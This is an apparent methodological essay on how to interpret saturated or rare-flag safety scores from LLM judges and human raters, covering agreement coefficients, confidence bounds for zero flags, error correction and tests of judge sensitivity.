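Gwet's argument about equally accurate raters has a similar gap, which matters to anyone who plans to act on the raters' flags. The two raters are still 95% accurate when 1% of items are harmful, but their flags are less reliable. For every 10,000 items, each rater would correctly flag 95 harmful ones and wrongly flag 495 harmless ones, so only 16% of their flags would be right.

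Much of the dispute is about what raters do when unsure. Gwet's correction, used in AC1, suits raters who toss a coin. But an inattentive person looking for a rare problem is more likely to answer "no", and a judge that doesn't recognise stereotypes would probably do the same. AC1 doesn't treat the resulting matches as luck, so it is a poor choice as the only figure for saturated safety scores. The same objection applies to raw agreement.

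Positive agreement avoids much of the argument. Cicchetti and Feinstein had already suggested that researchers might want separate figures for positive and negative responses. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) replies that summary coefficients aren't meant for every specific question, and that one can calculate any of them for a single category. That seems right, and with a rare label the specific question is usually the important one. Publishing the four counts from the two-by-two table lets readers calculate all these measures and see whether a kappa of 0.50 depends on two sentences.

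### Three clinicians and seven criteria

In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested how 25 models respond to people in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Three licensed clinicians marked whether responses from 75 of the benchmark's 718 conversations met each written criterion, which gave 2,908 majority labels. The table shows six of the seven dimensions. The last column applies the no-association formula to the published base rates (the share of criteria met).

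| Dimension | Base rate | Agreement | κ | AC1 | AC1 with no association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 0.05 | 0.928 | 0.274 | 0.920 | 0.90 |
| Avoids moralization | 0.90 | 0.859 | 0.206 | 0.828 | 0.78 |
| Harmless response | 0.85 | 0.844 | 0.387 | 0.791 | 0.66 |
| Actionable resources | 0.64 | 0.895 | 0.771 | 0.806 | 0.15 |
| Identifies the crisis | 0.75 | 0.751 | 0.332 | 0.604 | 0.40 |
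| De-escalation | 0.45 | 0.809 | 0.614 | 0.623 | 0.02 |

Rein and colleagues argue that kappa is misleading here because it makes moralization and disclaimers look like the least reliable dimensions, while they say clinicians agree most on these two. The two do have the highest AC1, but raw agreement is higher for actionable resources (89.5%) than for moralization (85.9%).

The AC1 of 0.828 for moralization is only slightly above the 0.78 that unrelated verdicts would produce. The clinicians agreed that most responses don't moralize, but they often disagreed about which ones do. We can calculate from the base rate and the overall agreement that when one clinician thought a response was moralizing, a second agreed only about 30% of the time. The figure for disclaimers is about the same.

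AC1 and raw agreement did help find a different problem. Both are lowest for identifying the crisis, where the clinicians gave the same verdict 75% of the time. Rein and colleagues checked whether the disagreement came from subtle messages or vague criteria and found that neither explained it. They concluded that the instructions never specified whether a response had to name the crisis or could show recognition by acting on it, an omission they can correct. The low kappa for moralization might have led to a similar discovery if they hadn't attributed it to the paradox.

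The same clinicians also rated the safety of 492 individual replies, but here Rein and colleagues discarded the labels as unreliable because the kappas were only 0.03 to 0.05. They don't report raw agreement or base rates for these ratings. If nearly all the replies were safe, the paradox could have lowered these kappas too.

Combining criteria can hide the problem. The clinicians' kappa is 0.640 across all seven criteria combined, but the seven separate kappas average 0.434. The combined kappa also reflects the clinicians' knowledge that disclaimers are usually missing and moralizing is usually absent, which requires no judgment about a particular response.

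### When a negative coefficient reflects real disagreement

A negative coefficient on lopsided labels can still be informative. In RedCode, the malicious-code set with a kappa of −0.081, the five judges were unanimous on 100 of the 160 prompts and split four to one on the other 60. If all five had dissented equally often and independently, about eight prompts would have had two or more dissenters, but none did. The most likely explanation is that one judge applied a different definition of code and produced most of the 60 splits. AC1 for RedCode works out to 0.83, which is "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale.

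Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a clearer case when they compared six judges with each other. The judges agreed 73.77% of the time on whether the English responses to the finance and hiring questions were safe, but alpha was −0.04. Skew only partly explains the low alpha, because more than a quarter of the comparisons between judges ended in disagreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges usually called them safe. If the 73.77% is an average over pairs of judges, AC1 would be about 0.65, or "substantial" agreement. For the violent and criminal requests, agreement on safety was 91.95% and alpha was 0.60.

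Three psychiatrists disagreed in a similar way in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). They rated 360 responses to mental-health prompts from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. For boundaries, which covers how clearly a response states the limits of an AI, alpha was −0.203 (95% interval −0.244 to −0.160). Jafari and colleagues read this as systematic disagreement in which some raters scored high when others scored low.

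One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%). The kappa paradox does not apply here because it requires high raw agreement, and the raters often disagreed. Rater C's average rating was 2.13, compared with 3.82 for Rater A and 3.54 for Rater B, and Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that Rater A had given a 4.

However, the ratings don't show that the psychiatrists ranked the responses in opposite orders. Rater C also gave a 2 to about 89% of the responses that Rater A had *not* given a 4, so Rater C's score depended very little on Rater A's. Alpha can be negative just because raters use different parts of the scale. If one person gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2, alpha is close to −1, although neither has rated any response above another. The intraclass correlation for boundaries was slightly positive, at 0.087, so the psychiatrists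 had a very weak tendency to rate the same responses higher.

The interviews support the idea that the raters used different standards. Rater C gave high marks only if a response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. For the 163 responses that Rater A scored 4 and Rater C scored 2, the average is 3, which neither rater chose.

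The harm ratings in the same study are near the top of the scale, with averages of 3.94 to 4.73 for severity and an alpha of −0.001. The psychiatrists' rubric defines 5 as no foreseeable harm. If they followed it, Rater C, who gave the highest severity ratings, found the responses the least harmful and was strict about disclaimers for some reason other than perceived harm. Jafari and colleagues instead take high scores to mean more harm and conclude that Rater C found the responses the most harmful.

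## What a score near the floor or ceiling can still tell

People use scores to rank models or outputs, to find out how common a problem is, and to find the outputs that have it. A saturated score is nearly useless for ranking, but it can still serve the other two purposes. The Stereotyping scores in the interview study can't rank the five models, but they show that flags are rare for all of them, and they identify eight sentences out of 3,560 for someone to read.

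### Ordering models and outputs

A yes-or-no verdict can rank two outputs only if they get different verdicts. When a judge flags a share p of all outputs, two random outputs get different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). That probability is 50% when p is 0.5, but only 1.1% for Gemini, which flagged 4 of 712 outputs for Stereotyping (p = 0.0056).

Exam designers use almost the same quantity. In the Rasch model, a standard model of test questions, one yes-or-no item provides p(1 − p) of information about a person's ability. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0056 at p = 0.0056, or about 1/45 as much. By this measure, Gemini's 712 verdicts help with ranking about as much as 16 verdicts from a judge that flags half the items.

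Larger samples help, but they have to be very large. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an evaluator needs 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. The same formula gives 44 prompts for rates of 50% and 25%, and about 6,600 if the higher rate is 4 in 712 and the lower is half that.

A judge can also reduce the number of human labels that an evaluation needs. Suppose a team has judge verdicts for many outputs and human labels for a small random sample of them. It can measure the judge's average error on the sample and subtract this from the judge's overall rate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on how much any unbiased method of this kind can gain:

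value of one human label ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between the judge's verdict and the true label on single outputs. The table applies the limit to the earlier example, in which a person and a judge each flag four of 712 outputs, and treats the person's labels as the truth:

| Shared flags | Raw agreement | ρ | 100 human labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | −0.006 | 100 |
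| 2 | 99.4% | 0.50 | 133 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.75 | 227 |

Raw agreement reveals almost nothing about how many labels a judge saves. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can reach any agreement rate from 50% to just below 100% and still save no labels.

They also prove that the gain can't exceed a factor of two if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model gets a good score. That rate is hard to beat on ordinary material. If 4 of 712 outputs contain stereotypes, the model does well 99.44% of the time, and a judge that never flags anything agrees with the truth equally often. A judge has to be more accurate than that before it can more than double the value of the human labels. In experiments on question-answering and chat benchmarks, yes-or-no judges exceeded a factor of two only when leading models from 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

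### Estimating how common a problem is

A small p(1 − p) makes a score less useful for ordering outputs, but it makes the estimate of a rate more precise. The standard error of a rate, its typical sampling error, is √[p(1 − p)/n]. With 712 outputs, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points for a rate of 50% and 0.3 points for a rate of 4 in 712.

Even zero flags provide an estimate. If the judge flags a share p of a model's outputs in the long run, the chance of no flags among n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a zero, we can set this chance to 5%:

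(1 − p)⁷¹² = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/712) = 0.42%

GPT-5.1 had no Stereotyping flags, so we can be 95% confident that the judge's long-run flag rate for it is below 0.42%. For small p, the calculation simplifies to p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is about 0.57%.

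A clean result can't give a lower limit above zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. It also can't distinguish between very low rates. A model with a true flag rate of 0.1% would get no flags in 712 outputs about half the time. By Kaur's method, which expresses this as a change in odds, a clean result on 712 outputs makes a rate of 1% about 36 times less likely relative to 0.5%, but makes 0.1% only 1.4 times less likely relative to 0.05%.

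Many evaluations instead report the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains why this fails near 0 and 1. If a model has no flags, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the evaluator knew the rate exactly. If it has very few flags, the interval includes negative rates. With 712 outputs, this happens at one to three flags.

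The table compares 95% intervals for three of the counts in the interview study. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval comes directly from the binomial distribution. The Wilson interval is an approximation that stays between 0 and 1.

| Flags in 712 | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.54% | 0% to 0.52% |
| 1 | −0.13% to 0.42% | 0.02% to 0.79% | 0.00% to 0.78% |
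| 4 | 0.01% to 1.11% | 0.22% to 1.44% | 0.15% to 1.43% |

(The upper limit for zero flags is 0.52% here and not 0.42% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at each end.)

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. They warn about evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, but when flags are rare, the number of flags matters more than the number of outputs. Even with a sample of 712, the normal approximation gives nonsensical intervals for four of the five models.

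All of these intervals assume independent outputs. The 712 excerpts came from only eight interviews, about 89 from each, and one teacher's remarks may resemble each other. As a first approximation, Kaur recommends dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the cluster size and r is the correlation within a cluster. If r were just 0.01, the 712 outputs would count as about 380 independent ones, and the limit for zero flags would rise from 0.42% to about 0.8%.

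### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

So far the rates have described how often the judge raises a flag, but an evaluator wants to know how many outputs actually contain stereotypes. Sensitivity is the share of truly bad outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good ones that it leaves alone. If π is the true share of bad outputs, flags come from two sources:

flag rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

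Solving for π gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

π = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It will flag 80 bad outputs and 45 good ones, or 12.5% of the total. The correction gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.10, the true share of bad outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for LLM judges, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from human-labelled outputs.

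When a problem is rare, small differences in a judge's specificity matter a great deal. A judge with 99.5% specificity would flag an average of 3.6 out of 712 clean outputs, so a count of four would be unremarkable. The judge in the interview study probably had higher specificity, since it raised only eight flags across all 3,560 outputs, and 99.5% specificity would have produced about 18 false ones. But a specificity of 99.78% would produce about eight flags even if none of the outputs contained a stereotype.

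The next table shows the corrected estimate for Gemini's four flags under different assumptions about the judge:

| Specificity | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.62% | 1.12% | 2.81% |
| 99.8% | 0.40% | 0.73% | 1.83% |
| 99.5% | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.32% |
| 99% | below zero | below zero | below zero |

A negative estimate means the judge raised fewer flags than false alarms alone should have produced. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar, sets such estimates to zero. The judge's specificity was 96.8% on the 94 dissimilar pairs in the calibration set. At that specificity, fewer than 23 flags in 712 would give an estimate of zero.

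To show that specificity is above 99.9%, people would have to check about 3,000 clean outputs without finding one false flag, by the rule of three. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) has the same problem when it searches police crash reports for cases involving pregnancy and fetal harm, which make up about one in a thousand reports. At that prevalence, even a slightly imperfect classifier produces more false positives than true cases, which makes the corrected count meaningless. The paper therefore applies the correction only within a preselected group of reports, 78% of which were real cases.

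A human-labelled sample of the same size may give a more precise estimate without the judge. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches, assuming that the judge has equal sensitivity and specificity and that the supply of outputs is unlimited. The judge helps most when about half of the outputs are bad. By their formula, a judge that is right 99% of the time gives a more precise corrected estimate than the human labels alone only if the true rate of bad outputs is between about 1% and 99%. For a rate of 0.5%, the judge would have to be right at least 99.5% of the time.

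Comparing models is also difficult because a judge may make different mistakes on each model's outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction formula. On biology questions, the J of one judge, Mistral Large, was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Using the same calibration for both models can reverse a comparison, and in one case Fiedler found that the corrected estimate favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Gemini's unfinished sentences in the interview study are a good reason to calibrate the judge separately for each model.

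### How low sensitivity weakens a zero

When there are no flags, specificity matters less and sensitivity becomes crucial. A true rate of π produces flags at a rate of at least sensitivity × π, so the limit on the true rate is the limit on the flag rate divided by sensitivity. For GPT-5.1's zero:

| Sensitivity | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.42% |
| 50% | 0.84% |
| 20% | 2.1% |
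| 5% | 8.4% |
| 0% | no limit |

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) gives an example where a flag rate of zero didn't mean there were no defects. It studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, with an automatic check that could flag a conversation as failed. The check flagged none of the 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help here, because its estimate can't rise above zero when the flag rate is zero.

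The cause was mostly how the developers had built the check. An LLM judge scored every conversation, but the check ignored those scores and responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the check still passed all of them. The judge's rubric was also too narrow. Of 114 notes about order confirmations or the contents of the cart, 113 ended up under "brand voice" because no category fit them.

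Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can use a score of zero to set an upper limit on the true rate without independent human data. That is right when the judge's sensitivity is unknown. But a zero does set a limit if human labels have shown that the judge catches at least half of the bad outputs, and this also holds for the new material.

Han and colleagues also kept the judge's explanations of its verdicts. As a simple check, a team in their position could search the explanations of *unflagged* outputs for words such as "stereotype" or "generalisation" and read the matches.

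### Judges that rank alike can differ in severity

A correlation with human ratings doesn't reveal whether a judge's scores are at the right level. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and compared them with human scores. The correlations were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the average scores were up to 219 points apart. Four of the judges show the pattern:

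| Judge | Correlation with human scores | Average difference from human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.50 | −23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | −147 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation of the 12 judges but scored essays 147 points too low on average. Such an offset matters once there is a pass mark. At a pass mark of 600, another judge, Nova Lite, failed 56% of all the essays when the human scores would have passed them. Adjusting its scores with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed when they should have failed. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and contain errors, but the 219-point gap between the judges doesn't depend on those scores.

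Judges also differ in how severely they rate harm. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 language models rated the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotypical associations. Gemini and Gemma models rated them as less harmful than people did, by about a full point for some attributes, while several OpenAI models gave ratings close to the human ones or slightly higher. A low average harm score could therefore come from harmless outputs or from a lenient judge.

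Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, found that LLM judges were lenient in a setting where errors could hurt patients. The study cut off the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations, then checked whether models admitted that information was missing or answered overconfidently. On 50 of the responses, two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%, while four LLM judges approved 66% to 84%.

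We can calculate sensitivity from the published counts. The stricter clinician rejected 24 responses, and GPT-5.5 rejected only 7 of these (29%), although it approved 25 of the 26 that the clinician approved. Grok 4.3 rejected 15 of the 24. GPT-5.5 rejected 6 of the 15 responses that the more lenient clinician rejected, so part of the gap depends on which clinician we use as the standard. Adding judges didn't solve the problem either, since the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 responses that all four judges approved.

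A team that used only GPT-5.5 would have measured an overconfidence rate of 16%, while the stricter clinician put it at 48%. If a judge this lenient flagged nothing in a larger set of similar responses, the upper limit on the true rate would be more than three times the upper limit on the judge's flag rate.

### Reading the flags

A person can read eight flagged sentences in a few minutes, whatever the judge's error rates. This manual check is necessary when problems are rare, because even an accurate judge's flags are often false alarms. If 0.2% of outputs contain stereotypes, more than half of the flags from a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity will be wrong.

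People checked every positive and borderline case in *Counting the Uncounted*. Bedrock's safety metrics don't have a borderline category, so a team that uses them could check the positive cases and any outputs whose explanations mention a possible problem.

One confirmed case can be stronger evidence than a long run of clean outputs, because it shows that the model can produce such a sentence. No number of clean outputs can rule that out. Kaur also compares how well the two kinds of evidence distinguish a given harm rate from half that rate. With 520 prompts, one harmful answer is more informative than a clean result if the given rate is below about 0.13%, but less informative if it is 1%.

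To find what the judge missed, people also have to read a random sample of the outputs it didn't flag. By the rule of three, if they find no stereotypes in 300 unflagged sentences, up to 1% of unflagged sentences could still contain one. In a set of 712, that would be about seven sentences, nearly twice as many as the judge flagged for Gemini.

### Safety scores as pass/fail conditions

Rare flags have almost no effect on an average. If a team averaged five metrics on a 1-to-5 scale, with Stereotyping reversed so that 5 is best, one flag in 712 outputs would lower the model's overall score by 0.001 points. A rise of 0.006 in the model's average Faithfulness score would offset the penalty for a hateful sentence.

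A team that doesn't want such trade-offs can require models to pass a safety check before it compares their quality scores. The simplest check is to reject any model with a flagged output, but this can reject models because of false alarms. At a specificity of 99.8%, a model that never writes a stereotype would have only a 24% chance of getting through 712 outputs without a flag. One solution is to count only the flags that a person has confirmed.

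Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, offer a statistical solution. The team chooses the highest acceptable true failure rate and converts it into a flag rate:

limit on flag rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × limit on true rate

It then subtracts a margin for sampling error and uncertainty about the judge, so that a model whose true rate is at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

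Suppose the limit is 1%, and human labels put the judge's sensitivity at 80% (from 100 stereotyped outputs) and its specificity at 99.8% (from 1,000 clean ones). The flag-rate limit is then 0.998%, or 7.1 flags in 712 outputs, and the margin lowers this to 2.4. Four of the models in the interview study would pass, with zero to two flags each, but Gemini would fail with four. Gemini's true rate could still be below 1%, but 712 outputs are too few to show that it is. If the judge's sensitivity were only 30%, only GPT-5.1 would pass.

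These sensitivity and specificity figures are invented because nobody has measured them for this judge on interviews. The margin relies on the normal approximation, which can be inaccurate near the floor, but an exact binomial calculation that treats the judge's error rates as known gives the same results here.

### Does a zero on harmless prompts mean anything?

One might object that this is beside the point, because a model that behaves well when it summarises a maths teacher's remarks could still behave badly when someone asks it about race or religion. Kaur states the general objection that a clean result on one set of prompts places no limit on the harm rate for another set, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. The harmful outputs could all come from prompts that are very rare in the test and very common in use.

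The objection is correct about risky prompts, but a model's record on a collection of such prompts is also a poor guide to its behaviour in everyday use. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale of textual similarity, prompts within the collections averaged 0.18 when compared with one another and 0.057 when compared with the real queries. A research team that plans to interpret more interviews with maths teachers learns more about how a model will behave by testing it on ordinary interviews than on requests for hate speech.

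The team can't extend the result to interviews on other subjects. Suppose 2% of a later project's excerpts are about racist incidents at school, and a model writes a stereotype in 10% of its interpretations of those excerpts and in none of the others. Its overall rate would be 0.2%, but a test on only the routine excerpts would find no stereotypes, however many outputs the judge scored.

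## Telling a uniform sample from an insensitive judge

A judge's scores can be saturated because the outputs are alike, or because the judge or its scale can't distinguish them. If 712 interpretations of maths interviews all get a "no" for Stereotyping, perhaps none of them contains a stereotype. But a judge that misses every stereotype would produce the same scores, and scoring more outputs wouldn't reveal the problem.

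To separate the two causes, an evaluator can make some outputs worse on purpose and see whether their scores change. People can also rate a sample of the ordinary outputs. The two results combine like this:

| | People agree on differences between ordinary outputs | People find no differences they agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Score changes when an output gets worse | The judge misses subtler differences, or the rubric leaves them out | The outputs are probably alike |
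| Score stays the same | The judge or its scale is insensitive | The judge is insensitive, and the outputs may be alike too |

In the interview study, the judge gave 59 of the 60 rated outputs its top score for Coherence, although the human ratings of interpretive coherence varied. This difference is probably due to how the rubric defines coherence. The study includes neither check for Stereotyping.

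### Planting defects

To plant defects, an evaluator damages good outputs in a known way and has the judge score both versions. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, did this with a Salesforce customer-support agent that talks and listens at the same time. They used 152 undamaged conversations with various accents and conditions, such as whispering or interruptions, and 57 clips with a planted defect. Three people, who didn't know which clips had defects, scored all 209 recordings from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same recordings directly from the audio.

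On audio clarity, the results depended heavily on the damaged clips:

| Audio clarity | All 209 recordings | 152 undamaged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Average ρ between two people | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Average ρ between the judge and a person | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Judge within one point of the average human rating | 89.0% | 92.8% |

The undamaged conversations had an average human rating of 4.59, so there was little difference in quality to rank. The judge's correlation of 0.04 therefore doesn't show that it is insensitive, since people hardly agreed with each other either.

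High agreement within one point doesn't show that the judge is sensitive. A judge that gave every recording a 5 would be within one point whenever the average human rating was at least 4. We can work out its results from the published counts:

| Dimension | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A judge that always gives a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accent handling | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Speech clarity | 90.9% | 88.5% |
| Audio clarity | 89.0% | 87.1% |
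| Pronunciation of names and numbers | 66.5% | 91.4% |

For speech clarity, Krippendorff's alpha between the three people was −0.15. Sayyad and colleagues attribute this to the ceiling and point to the 90.9% agreement, but that figure compares the judge with the average of the three people. The three people were all within one point of each other on only 50.7% of recordings. One averaged 3.74, while the others averaged 4.71 and 4.85, and their rankings were almost unrelated. The negative alpha therefore reflects real disagreement as well as a ceiling, and these ratings can't show whether the judge's speech clarity scores are right.

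The planted defects are more informative. Sayyad and colleagues counted a detection when the score fell by at least one point from that of the undamaged recording. These are some of the results:

| Defect | Dimension | Detected by people | Detected by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud noise | Audio clarity | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Clipping (cutting off the loudest peaks) | Audio clarity | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
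| Reduced sample rate | Audio clarity | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Loud noise | Pronunciation of names and numbers | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Clipping | Naturalness of speech | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

When scoring audio clarity, the judge detected the defect in every noisy recording but in none of the clipped ones, so one type of defect isn't enough to test a judge. The noise was also an easy test, because it was louder than the agent's loudest half-second of speech. But clipping lowered the judge's naturalness scores in half the cases. Sayyad and colleagues think the judge detected the distortion but scored it as unnatural speech, so it's worth checking how a defect affects every dimension.

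They report that the judge was at least as sensitive as people on 45 of the 48 combinations of defect and dimension. But 41 of these showed no significant difference, with at most eight clips per combination. A stricter test that accounts for people and the judge scoring the same clips leaves only two significant differences. In these, the judge missed clipping when scoring audio clarity and noise when scoring pronunciation.

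Some of the judge's detections may be due to chance. After a cut of less than half a second, its score for the audio quality of interruptions fell in five of eight clips, while the average human rating didn't fall by a point in any. The judge's scores can vary between runs, and a single score can fall by a point more easily than an average of three ratings. Scoring each undamaged recording several times would show how often a drop of this size happens without a defect.

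A team could run the same kind of test for stereotyping by taking 50 clean interpretations and adding to each a stereotype that the teacher never expressed, some blatant and some mild. It should also make control versions that add a harmless remark about the same group, such as "the girls worked in pairs". Without these controls, a judge that flags any mention of girls would appear to detect stereotypes. If the judge flagged 45 of the 50 stereotypes, the 95% interval for its sensitivity to stereotypes like these would be 79% to 96%.

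### Using material with a wide range

Planted defects only include problems the evaluator has thought of. Another option is to use material in which the amount of harm already varies.

For *StereoTales*, 23 models wrote roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages, each about a character with one specified attribute. Statistical tests found 1,580 associations, which are pairs of attributes that appeared together unusually often. Some were harmless, such as old people being retired, and others were harmful, such as people with high incomes being Jewish. Then 247 people in the UK rated how far each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, with about eight ratings per association. The same 23 models also rated the associations.

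The average rating from 23 models correlated with the average human rating (Pearson 0.64, Spearman 0.62). Language models can therefore distinguish harmful stereotypes from harmless patterns reasonably well when the material includes both. A single judge would probably do worse than this average. The task was also easier than a judge's usual one, because the models rated associations the study had already identified instead of having to find them in a text.

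The models' sensitivity also depended on the subject of the stereotype. They rated stereotypes about age, income, religion, immigration status and some other subjects 0.13 to 0.31 points less harmful than people did, but rated gender stereotypes 0.12 points more harmful. A test that uses only stereotypes about girls could therefore overstate a judge's sensitivity to stereotypes about poor families.

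Some stereotypes are visible only across many outputs. A story in which a woman works as an administrator isn't necessarily stereotyping, but a model that keeps giving women this job has a stereotype. *StereoTales* measures this with lift:

lift = share of stories with b among those with a / share of stories with b overall

If 30% of the stories about women had a main character in an administrative job, compared with 10% of all stories, the lift would be 3. The study kept statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2, and every model produced between 20 and 45 that were harmful. A judge that read one story at a time could correctly score nearly every story as harmless and still miss the pattern.

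*Redirected, Not Removed* got varied responses by using prompts designed to elicit stereotypes. When models had to assign people from two groups to a higher- and a lower-status role, 7% of GPT-5.4-mini's answers were stereotypical, compared with 98% of Kimi-K2's. Two authors labelled 150 responses, balanced by task, type of bias and model. Cohen's kappa for the stereotype labels was 0.79 between the authors and the judge, and 0.87 between the two authors. This human check was especially important because GPT-5.4-mini was both the judge and one of the tested models.

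The prompts have to vary too. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave stereotypical answers to 99% of the fill-in-the-blank prompts it answered, but to only 15% of those where it chose how a story continues. An evaluator who used only the second task might conclude that the model rarely stereotypes.

### Comparing models that should differ

Sometimes there are no human labels. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) instead checked whether an automated safety test could separate normal models from "abliterated" ones, which have been modified to remove their refusal behaviour. In each test, an auditor model talked to the target model as a user, and a judge model graded the conversation. They used eight Norwegian scenarios on safety and law, ran each combination of models ten times, and converted the grades to a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

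The measure of separation was AUROC, the chance that a random run of the normal model scores higher than a random run of the abliterated model. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00 with the more capable local auditors and judges.

They also measured how much the scores depended on each of the three models, using partial eta squared:

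partial η² = variation due to one factor / (variation due to that factor + unexplained variation)

The effect size was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Each figure leaves out the variation due to the other two factors, so the three can add up to more than 1. The target mattered most, as it should, but the auditor and judge also had substantial effects, so a score means little unless you know which auditor and judge produced it.

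This test shows that the scores respond to a large difference in safety, but a judge could pass it and still miss milder problems. Gautam and colleagues therefore also compared their judges with GPT-5. Of the failures that GPT-5 rated "critical" or "high", the smallest judge rated 44% "low" or "pass", the two largest local judges about 10%, and GPT-5 itself 4% when it graded them again. A judge with a 44% miss rate could still rank the models correctly, so a correlation might not reveal the problem. The comparison treats GPT-5's ratings as correct and doesn't show whether people would agree with them.

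They also found that the auditor can cause saturation. When GPT-5 played the user, even the normal models scored close to the floor, and the differences between them almost disappeared. Questions that are too easy could push scores to the ceiling. A uniform set of outputs therefore doesn't prove that the models behave alike in general.

An interview team could test the judge by having one model interpret the same excerpts twice, once normally and once with instructions to generalise about social groups. If the Stereotyping scores barely changed, the team should read both sets of interpretations before concluding that the judge is insensitive, because the model may not have followed the instructions.

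### When the rubric or scale hides differences

*Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared three AI systems that wrote maths and science activities for schools. The LLM judge gave all 120 activities, which were made with four different models, the highest score of 3 for both alignment with learning goals and active learning. Twenty teachers rated 30 of the activities and scored the systems differently on active learning (p = .014).

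That is only weak evidence of an insensitive judge. The teachers' agreement on active learning was close to chance (kappa = 0.05), and with four criteria, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below .0125. In their written comments, the teachers clearly preferred one system, praising its creativity and ready-to-use worksheets. The criteria don't directly cover either quality, so even a perfectly accurate judge could have missed them.

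A judge can also crowd its scores together when quality varies. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 artificial chatbot conversations written to vary in quality. On the four graded criteria, the judge's scores matched the reference labels exactly in only 38% to 58% of cases, but were within one step in 85% to 93%. The judge's scores tended to cluster at the ends of the scale. The rank correlations were still 0.70 to 0.79, so the judge could order the conversations fairly well.

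The same judge recognised 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. If nearly all of a chatbot's mistakes were overlong answers, this judge would make its answers look uniformly good. A varied set also exposes a bad judge quickly. In a separate comparison on these conversations, Llama 3.1 8B had an average kappa of about zero, while Gemini reached 0.68. The reference labels came from a language model, although half of the conversations were checked in a second round of annotation.

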